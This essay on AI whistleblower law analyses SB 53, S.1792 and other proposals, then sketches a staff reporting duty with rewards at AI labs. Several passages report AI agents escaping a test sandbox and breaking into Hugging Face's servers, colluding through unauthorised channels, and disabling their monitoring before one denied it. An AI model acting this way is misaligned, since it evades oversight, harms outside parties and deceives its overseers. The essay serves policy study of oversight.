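Companies must also notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities" under these provisions, either with a workplace poster or in writing every year, although the provisions give employees no responsibilities.

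### How the two invented findings would fare

SB 53 would do little to protect the engineer whose model wrote a method for breaking into routers. The law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a person would be using the model's method. She also may not be a covered employee. If she told the attorney general about the danger, SB 53 would probably protect her only if the company had also broken a law.

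Her report could still affect the company's legal position. If the company had published test results that put the model well below this level, it could defend them as an honest mistake. That defence would be harder to use if the company repeated the results after hearing from her. This is a good reason for the law to make sure such findings reach management, but it also gives a manager a reason not to want them in writing.

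The researcher's finding fits the Act much better, because his model switched off a logging tool during ordinary work and then lied about it, which looks like the fourth kind of incident. The company would still have to decide whether three sessions in 400 showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it decided they did, it would have 15 days to tell the state.

The 15 days run from when the developer "discovers" the incident, but the Act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If the researcher says nothing, or his manager files it under "occasional errors", the company could argue that the 15 days never began. Requiring staff to report such findings would make that argument harder, because the finding would have to reach someone who could recognise it as an incident.

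The internal channel is also slow for a launch five weeks away. The researcher might get his first update only a few days before the launch, and the directors might not see his report until weeks after it. He may not stay anonymous either. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Act doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

### How the bill was narrowed

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and company officers as well as employees. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written just before the final votes, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". The changes removed the protection for contractors and the requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made several kinds of incident reportable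 only if they caused harm. Assessments of models used inside the company would go to the state in confidence instead of to the public.

By contrast, the final law lowered the number of people a risk must threaten, from more than 100 in the earlier draft that LawAI analysed to more than 50.

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, found that most of the bill's restrictions on whistleblowers appeared between 2 and 5 September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed for limits because they worried about trade secrets and about employees using the protection unfairly against them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved.

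According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another trade association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it. Wiener's staff told the Public Press that he had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance", but these statements don't establish who asked for which change.

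The amendment removed contractors' protection for reporting both inside and outside the company. Trade secrets are a reasonable concern when someone takes information outside, but a poor reason to restrict internal reporting, because a contractor who warns the lab's own safety officer reveals nothing to a competitor.

### Whether the protection is real

Critics told the San Francisco Public Press that the law, which appears to protect whistleblowers, mostly protects companies from them. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported an early draft, said employees would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. The paper's comparison with aviation, car and railway safety laws lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs.

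Rosenberg's criticism is too harsh, because a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt and needs only reasonable cause to believe the risk exists. But Rosenberg is right that the threshold is hard to apply. An employee who sees a model behaving oddly can rarely tell whether it might cause $1 billion of damage or $100 million.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees can use the internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but they are protected from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause" to believe it. The researcher with three odd sessions might therefore use the channel as the law intends, be identified, and then lose a retaliation case because his evidence of danger was too weak.

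Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. The Public Press replied that laws for other dangerous industries have done this for years. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticised the law but credited it with providing a secure channel, protecting internal reports and requiring that staff be told their rights. By contrast, Out of Control's *More on SB 53* argues that the whistleblower provisions have "serious side-effects" and notes that California employees already had significant protection.

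The protection is real but narrow for members of a lab's safety team, and close to "illusory" for a contractor or an engineer on an ordinary product team who finds a danger that breaks no law.

From 1 January 2027, the law requires the attorney general to report every year on the staff reports that office has reviewed, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. Neither has to count reports that employees make only to their company, so the figures won't show how well the internal channels work.

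### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, in December 2025. The San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, lobbied to align the bill with SB 53. The governor proposed replacing it with text almost word for word from California's law, but the sponsors kept stronger rules on accountability and liability.

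New York relies on its existing employment law to protect whistleblowers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI explains that this law covers contractors and applies even if the danger threatens only one person. The engineer with the router would be much better protected in New York than in California, although neither state requires her to report.

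In the European Union, staff can use an AI whistleblower channel to report to the AI Office, which oversees the most capable models. According to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), the EU's Whistleblowing Directive requires recipients to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A law for internal AI reports could copy the seven-day limit, but three months would again be too long to wait for feedback.

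### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A pending federal bill, Senator Chuck Grassley's S.1792, would protect AI workers who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The comparison below draws on that account and on a detailed analysis in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026).

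| | SB 53 | S.1792 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees responsible for critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| How serious the danger must be | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | "Substantial and specific" |
| Who can receive the report | Certain people inside the company, the attorney general, a federal authority | Certain people inside the company, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
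| Anonymous internal channel | Required at large developers | Not required |
| Duty on staff to report | None | None |
| Reward for reporting | None | None |

S.1792 has a serious weakness for internal reporting. It protects reports about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The wording also might not protect the first person to raise the alarm. When the researcher tells his manager about the logging tool, the company hasn't had a chance to respond, so he might have no failure to report. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase.

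They also want the bill to mention shares. An employee who wins a retaliation case would get double their lost pay, but courts have not settled whether this includes shares that the employee has not yet fully earned. Suppose a lab dismisses a researcher who earns $300,000 a year in cash and has $2 million in unearned shares, and a court reinstates her after two years. If the court counts only cash, she gets $1.2 million, but if the shares are gone, she lost $2.6 million.

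The bill would also probably not protect outside evaluators from retaliation by a lab, because they don't work for it. Labs often invite independent organisations to test a model before release, and these organisations' staff may be the first to see that a lab has misreported the results. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, which makes this gap more important.

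In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

### Other proposals in Congress

Most of the broader federal proposals focus on companies and regulators. A House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, includes some whistleblower protections. In July, House members introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none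 had reached the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Three major proposals were under discussion in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have advanced models tested and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

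These proposals could make staff reports more useful even without requiring or rewarding them. The Institute for Law & AI points out that under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken a law. If a regulator could delay a release, employees would have more reason to expect their reports to get results, and managers would have more reason to fear an internal report that might reach the regulator. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could still add its own reporting duty.

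### Whether the experts want duties or payments

Published reform proposals focus on protecting people who report. Ganz and Koch recommend covering more people, fining companies based on their revenue, and having the board, rather than executives or company lawyers, run the internal reporting channel. Their guide doesn't recommend requiring staff to report or rewarding them for it. Bullock and Arnold asked California for a secure government hotline. They also praised S.1792 because it imposes no affirmative obligations on companies, which makes it cheap to comply with and easier to pass. A law with a reporting duty would lose some of that advantage.

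Gitau and colleagues come closest to proposing a payment. They suggest that employees who suffer retaliation could receive their unearned shares early, and they compare this with the SEC's rewards as an incentive to report. But it would pay only people whom the company had punished. An employee whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem would get nothing, though that is the outcome an internal reward should pay for.

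These analysts come from a small group of organisations that work on AI law or support whistleblowers, and several of them have written together. They don't discuss a duty to report, but that doesn't mean they considered and rejected one. Beri and Baker did consider payment, and favoured it for reports to a government office.

### What a duty with rewards would need

A legislature that added a duty to report and a reward for reporting to SB 53 would first have to extend the law's protection beyond the safety team, because it would be unfair to penalise other engineers for not reporting if they weren't protected when they did. The duty and the protection should also require the same level of evidence, so if staff must report a suspicion, a good-faith suspicion has to be enough to protect them.

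A duty to report could accidentally weaken protection for those who report. Ganz and Koch warn that employers may deny protection for "duty speech", meaning reports that people make as part of their normal work, by arguing that they were only doing their job. Safety researchers and testers already face this risk. If the law required everyone to report, employers could use the same argument against all staff, so the law would have to protect duty speech explicitly.

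The US Constitution also limits what the state can compel, because it protects people from having to incriminate themselves. An internal report may not stay internal, since the company may have to send an incident report to the state, which may share it with federal authorities. An engineer who accidentally let a model onto the internet would therefore need immunity like that given to Danish pilots, at least if her mistake might be a crime. To limit defensive reporting, the penalty for silence should apply only to people who understood what they had seen, unlike the British penalty for bank staff.

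Many foreign staff work on visas that depend on their employer. They might lose money if they are penalized for not reporting, but could lose the right to stay in the country if their employer retaliates against them for reporting. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of visa sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation, and letting the employee stay and work while the case continues.

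SB 53 already prevents companies from using confidentiality agreements to block covered employees' protected reports, and that rule would have to extend to everyone under the reporting duty. Gitau and colleagues would go further and copy an SEC rule that forbids agreements that might discourage a report, even if no court would enforce them. This matters because an employee who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement may not know that part of it is void.

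Trade secret law is harder for a state to change. LawAI explains that a federal law gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who took an ignored finding to a regulator might have no violation to report. Only Congress could extend the federal immunity to dangers that break no law. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal government contract, which could exempt some military work from a new duty.

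Rewarding internal reports requires someone to judge whether they are sound. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine when a company breaks the Act, but it gives nobody outside the company the job of judging those reports.

A large developer could adopt part of this approach without waiting for a new law. If it wrote a staff reporting duty and a scale of rewards into its published safety framework, SB 53 would require it to keep those promises. Any employee could report a broken promise to the attorney general, who could seek a fine of up to $1 million. The state still could not punish an employee for staying silent. The company could also rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

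## How AI companies handle staff concerns, and what happened in 2026

SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel but leaves most of the details to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on how staff can raise concerns. The turbulence at OpenAI in 2026 gives some idea of whether dangerous findings inside AI companies go unreported or reach managers who do too little about them.

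### What the companies have published

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors. It separates AI safety concerns from misconduct. A safety concern can be any good-faith worry that a model might cause harm, and the policy's examples include unsafe model behaviour and risks from new capabilities. So the engineer with the router and the researcher with the three odd sessions could both use the policy without showing that anyone had broken a rule.

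OpenAI asks staff to raise concerns through ordinary discussion first. Anyone who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks a problem needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team. They can do so anonymously through the Integrity Line, which lets Compliance reply without learning who they are. Compliance then consults specialists and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may leave the matter with the current decision-makers, or take it to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

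That check would suit the logging case, where the executives had heard only about "occasional errors in tool use". However, OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation. The company aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but for safety concerns it promises only to tell the person who raised them when the review has ended.

OpenAI expects managers to escalate issues promptly, which is close to a duty to report, but it only asks other staff to speak up. Its policy contains no reward for reporting or penalty for silence.

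The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company staff who raise concerns, had sent OpenAI criticisms of an earlier version of its Raising Concerns Policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier company and found that it wholly or partly met 8 of 13 recommendations. AIWI counted the new deadlines among the improvements, although they are part of the misconduct procedure. It found no right of appeal and no clear sign that staff could enforce the company's promises in court.

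Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models become more capable. According to AIWI, staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software, and the channel seems to be open to research partners and evaluators too. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published when AIWI wrote. The researcher could use the anonymous channel if the logging problem breached the scaling policy, but he might have to work out whether it did.

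Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Its staff could use the channels in Google's general code of conduct, which forbids retaliation and covers contractors.

Outsiders have less information about Microsoft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. Microsoft received 25% on whether it has an executive in charge of risk, because Microsoft's framework mentions a similar role but doesn't describe it in detail.

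The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares reporting policies at nine companies, using public documents and the companies' own survey answers up to early June. The table shows some of its scores, out of 10, for five of the companies.

| What the policy provides | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent recipient for reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
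| A separate route for reports about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A right to appeal against the outcome | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular measurement of how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are based on promises, some of which are hard to check. Google DeepMind scores well without a public policy, so its marks probably depend largely on what it told the institute. OpenAI got full marks for having a separate route for reports about executives, but AIWI could not find one in the published policy.

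### What staff know about their own channels

AIWI's campaign for AI companies to publish their reporting policies has more than 35 signatories. AIWI also wants the companies to publish results, such as how many reports they receive, how many they resolve and how many reporters later leave. AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that such policies contain no trade secrets and cites a study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published figures on their cases. In January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies.

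Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* quotes AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, as saying that an AI company had sent the campaign a cease-and-desist letter. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors at frontier companies, and says a large share did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey reported feeling uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had attended training on how to report.

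AIWI doesn't give the number of people it interviewed or the percentage who were unaware, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity. The answers justify looking further, but they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. A larger survey by AIWI and Coventry University may help. They have invited staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, Meta and xAI to answer questions about barriers to speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI has promised to report the results but will not compare companies.

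AIWI also warns staff that internal reporting can be risky, citing research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting. If nine in ten people report internally, they will make up about nine in ten retaliation cases even when both are equally risky.

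### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, after a dispute over the agreements it asked departing staff to sign. Kokotajlo, the researcher who had risked nearly $2 million of shares by refusing to sign one, was among 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. About half of them signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

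The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risks that were still legal. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish people who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. These requests for permission and protection suggest that the 13 signatories, at least, already had enough motive to report.

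In July, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes Senator Grassley, who said the company's practices seemed to discourage people from speaking up and from receiving "due compensation" for it. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar reports to regulators. If an agreement makes staff give up a regulator's reward, it removes that incentive to report. German law protects inventors from a similar loss by banning advance waivers of their rewards.

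OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism from future contracts and released most former staff from it. Anthropic removed similar terms and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns, according to AIWI. Speaking out evidently didn't end the careers of some of the letter's named signatories. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and two former OpenAI employees who signed now work at Anthropic. Nobody can follow the careers of those who signed anonymously.

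### The break-in at Hugging Face

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned feature for AI-generated erotica. Sayidali and colleagues write that the firing came within weeks of her objecting to the feature and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. People inside the company already knew about her objection, so a duty to report would have added nothing.

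The July incident is a better test. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

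Someone at OpenAI may have seen a warning sign beforehand. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) accuse OpenAI of failing to monitor the agents' reasoning even after it had caught them breaking their confinement to collude. The three are critics of the company who help whistleblowers, and they don't say who caught the agents or whom that person told.

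Those missing details determine whether a duty to report would have helped. If an engineer noticed the collusion and filed it as an ordinary bug, a duty to send such findings to a safety officer might have led someone to stop the test in time. If the managers in charge already knew and let the test continue, one more report would probably have changed little. It is also possible that nobody read most of the agents' reasoning until after the attack, in which case staff would have had no evidence from it to report. A reward might have helped a little more than a duty there, because it gives staff a reason to read the logs.

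Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. News of other incidents followed, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. By their account, OpenAI kept at least one of these quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

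If that account is right, people at OpenAI who could have disclosed at least one incident already knew about it. Paying staff for internal reports would not have made the company tell outsiders any sooner. A legal duty to report incidents, such as the 15-day rule in SB 53, addresses that delay more directly, but only for incidents serious enough to meet the law's definition.

### The October dismissals

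On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter disputing the allegation. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI's policy says Compliance may take a safety concern to two of these bodies.

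The two sides agree on very little beyond the dismissals themselves.

| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and says that talking to METR was his job | All three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information |
| Balesni | He worked on commitments across companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and removed sensitive details before sharing material | The same |
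| Wang | She accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes | The same |
| Reason for the dismissals | Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests | A "breach of trust", unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out |

OpenAI has not published the details of its investigation, so outsiders can't judge which account is more accurate. Neither Chan nor Koch describes a particular dangerous finding that the three reported and the company ignored. We can therefore learn little from the case about whether such findings are heard inside the company, and more about what staff may risk when their work involves talking to outsiders.

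OpenAI's policy protects reports to government authorities, but METR isn't one, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The Future of Life Institute had scored OpenAI zero for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies, using evidence it gathered about four months before the dismissals. An internal reporting duty would not protect those reports, since it covers only what people tell their employer. Someone who works with an outside evaluator also needs to know in advance what they may share.

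If Wang did report her own mistake within minutes, as she says, and OpenAI then used it against her, colleagues who make a similar mistake have good reason to keep quiet. Danish aviation law tries to solve this problem, and a similar rule would probably have protected her. OpenAI has not confirmed that the email was a reason for her dismissal.

The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI discussed the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". That is their impression, and nobody has published a survey of staff before and after. But even a small rise in fear could outweigh a reward. Suppose the researcher with $2 million in shares had put the chance of losing them at 5%, and the news raised his estimate to 10%. His expected loss from reporting would rise by $100,000, four times what the reward in the earlier example was worth to him.

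### Staff who speak in public

In July 2026, nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI and slow it down, more than 100 times as many as signed the "Right to Warn" letter. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* describes the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, who wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague who had not resigned, publicly agreed that the danger was real, though he put the chance below 10% over the next decade.

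These people were not hiding their views from their employers, and Anthropic's risk report acknowledges the concern, according to Hubinger. But an opinion about where the technology is heading is different from a dangerous finding. Someone can sign a letter about superintelligence without mentioning an odd transcript they saw, and the transcript may be more useful to the safety team.

Mills's November report in Axios comes closer to actual findings, because employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about particular unreleased models. According to the report, many people inside knew of a problem. Executives evidently knew at least that staff were worried, since Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold back. We can only infer whether they had seen the specific test results behind the worry. A duty to report might have helped those results reach them intact, but it could not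 have settled the disagreement about what to do with the evidence, including whether to release the models.

### Unreported, or reported and unheeded

These events can be read as showing that AI companies already find out about many of their problems, and that the main obstacle is what managers do next. OpenAI had reportedly caught its agents colluding before the attack and knew about another incident for weeks before outsiders did. AIWI examined six cases of named whistleblowers, including Timnit Gebru, who raised concerns about AI ethics research at Google. In all six, the person tried internal channels before going outside, and the company eventually made some kind of change.

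The companies' safety frameworks also leave managers a lot of freedom. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. Both assessments rely heavily on what companies put in writing, so actual practice may be better or worse.

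If this reading is right, rewards for staff would mostly add to the reports that managers already neglect. Paying people to investigate the reports would be a better use of the money, and a rule requiring someone to answer them would help even more.

The opposing reading is that the public sees only the cases that got out. An engineer who never mentions her router finding leaves no complaint, resignation letter or news story. People whose warnings were ignored are much more likely to end up in the newspapers, because they know they gave a warning and have a reason to be angry.

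Suppose staff at one lab notice 100 dangerous findings in a year. They keep quiet about 50 and report the other 50, and managers ignore 20 of those reports. If a quarter of the ignored reports and one in 50 of the unreported findings become public, the public would see five ignored warnings and one case of silence, although silence was two and a half times as common. For the same reason, we can't tell from the six named whistleblowers which problem is more common.

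AIWI's interviews give some direct evidence that staff stay silent, since people who don't know how a channel works are unlikely to use it. The frameworks give another reason to suspect silence. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies made almost no commitment to look for previously unknown risks, so a finding that fits none of the listed categories may surface only if one employee decides to mention it.

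The 2026 events favour the first explanation for large incidents, which soon involve too many people to stay unknown inside a company. They are much weaker evidence about small early signs. Both explanations can also apply to the same finding. In the logging case, the manager's summary kept the finding from reaching the executives. To the researcher, it would look as if the warning had been ignored, while the executives would not know that anyone had raised one.

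Companies could help distinguish the two explanations by publishing how many findings staff report and what happens to each. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies a score of zero for measuring this. After each incident, investigators could also establish when an employee first saw evidence of the problem and who heard about it next.

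## A reporting duty with rewards, designed for an AI lab

This scheme is the author's own illustration, and no government or company has proposed it. It would apply to the large frontier developers that SB 53 already covers. Several of its choices draw on *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams, railways and health care.

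Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both teach people about dangers and hold someone accountable for them, because the two aims need opposite rules. People won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. The scheme therefore divides the work among three parties. Staff report to a findings officer inside the lab. An outside panel, which cannot fine the lab, settles disputes and pays the rewards. A regulator takes over only when the lab fails to answer.

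| Element | Choice | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What staff must report | A short list of events, with a voluntary channel for everything else | Any serious danger |
| Who must report | Everyone who works with unreleased models or their logs, including contractors and visiting evaluators | The safety team |
| Deadline | A short notice within 2 working days, and a full report 5 working days later | One full report |
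| Recipient | A findings officer whom the board appoints and whose pay doesn't depend on launches | A manager or a regulator |
| Reply to the reporter | Acknowledgement within 2 working days of the notice, and a decision with reasons within 10 | A reply when the lab is ready |
| If the lab doesn't reply | The report passes to the regulator automatically | The reporter decides whether to go outside |
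| Reward | A fixed sum from an industry fund | A bonus from the employer or a share of a fine |
| Penalty for silence | A fine of up to $50,000 from the regulator for knowingly hiding a listed event | Dismissal |

### What staff would have to report

| Kind of finding | Event | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model completes a dangerous task that its last formal tests put beyond it | Once |
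| Capability | Someone finds a way round a safeguard against weapons or cyberattacks | It works twice |
| Alignment | The model switches off, weakens or evades monitoring | Once, unless a written test plan predicted it |
| Alignment | The model uses a network, account or password that nobody gave it, or agents exchange messages through a channel that nobody set up | Once, unless a written test plan predicted it |

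Both invented findings would qualify. The router method was well beyond the model's last test results, and the logging problem would have met the threshold after one session instead of three.

The alignment entries describe things that models have already done. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covers incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys. In another, models used an internal software store as a message board. A month later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said that agents had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one of them then denied it. The list leaves out ordinary false statements, which are probably too common for a duty to report them to be useful.

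The main alternative is to define reportable events by the harm they could cause, as SB 53 does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Such definitions suit a company's report to the government, but inside a lab they would miss most early warnings. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

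A list can only include dangers that somebody has already imagined, so staff could report other concerns through the voluntary channel, with the same protection and right to a reply. Nobody could punish them for not using it.

### From the first notice to the regulator

The short notice would take a few minutes to write and cover what happened, which model was involved, and where the transcripts are. The full report would add the exact prompts, the safeguards that were active, and any sign of deception or cooperation between agents. METR wants independent investigators to establish similar facts after an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation can take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could supply the basic facts sooner. Wei and Heim favour the same two-stage approach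 for companies reporting severe incidents to the government.

For the researcher whose manager had a launch in five weeks, or 25 working days, the timetable would run as follows.

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | He recognises what the transcripts show |
| 2 | He sends the short notice |
| 4 | The findings officer acknowledges it |
| 7 | He sends the full report |
| 12 | The officer must accept the finding, reject it with reasons, or order more tests by a fixed date |
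| 12 | If the officer has not replied, the regulator receives the report |
| 17 | The regulator decides whether to delay the launch |
| 25 | The planned launch |

Ten working days should be enough for a first decision. In its September 2026 procedure, OpenAI promises to publish straightforward incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, Fried and Sabin report. Any employee can flag an incident, but if the reviewers overrule them, they can appeal only to senior leaders. The EU's AI Office would be too slow as a backstop for this launch, since it allows itself three months to reply to whistleblowers and six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

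Because an unanswered report is passed on automatically, the researcher doesn't have to decide whether to escalate it, which could look disloyal. If he disagreed with a rejection, he could ask the panel to review it. The panel would have one lawyer and two engineers, like the German arbitration board, but its interim decisions would bind the lab. If the danger was immediate, he could go straight to the regulator.

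The panel would be separate from the regulator because staff may trust it more. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for American aviation, and Wei and Heim attribute part of its success to the fact that NASA doesn't regulate airlines. But only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar system that NASA runs for railways, so the law would also have to make participation compulsory for labs.

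To protect reporters' names, the scheme could borrow a method that *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes for AI agents. The method replaces each name with a pseudonym, stores the link between the two in a vault that only designated investigators can open, and records every access. In a small team, colleagues might still guess who reported.

### The reward

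| Severity | First report of a problem | Independent sighting of a known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: would justify stopping a release | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Serious: needs a new safeguard or test | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Sound, but needs no change | $1,000 | $250 |

The panel would judge severity by what the problem could do after release, so nobody would gain by waiting to report it. It would pay half the reward after confirming from the server logs that the event had happened, and the other half once someone had reproduced it. The number of attempts to reproduce it would depend on how rare the behaviour was, so the logging problem would get about 400.

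The money would come from a yearly levy on frontier developers. If six of them paid $2 million each, the fund would have $12 million. That would cover 40 severe findings, 200 serious ones and 1,000 minor ones at the first-report rates, with $2 million left for the panel's costs. Each lab would pay the same levy no matter how many rewards its staff earned, so it would save no money by calling a sound report worthless.

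Members of a team would share one reward, equally unless they agreed otherwise. Because the total is fixed, adding a manager who contributed nothing would reduce everyone else's share. Team members might leave out a colleague who contributed, so the panel would wait 30 days for other claims before paying.

Cash is a better reward than shares. Employees usually receive shares over several years and can lose them if they are dismissed, so paying the reward in shares gives the company more to take away in retaliation. If the researcher faced a 10% chance of losing all his shares, a $100,000 reward in shares would be worth about $90,000 to him. The shares would also give him another reason to want the launch to succeed.

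Immunity helps only people who made a mistake. The scheme would offer it instead of a reward when staff report problems in their own work.

### What would change the researcher's decision

If publicised dismissals have raised the researcher's chance of losing his $2 million in shares to 10%, his expected loss is $200,000. Adding $10,000 for effort and awkwardness brings the expected cost of reporting to $210,000.

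| Measure | How much of the $210,000 it offsets |
|---|---|
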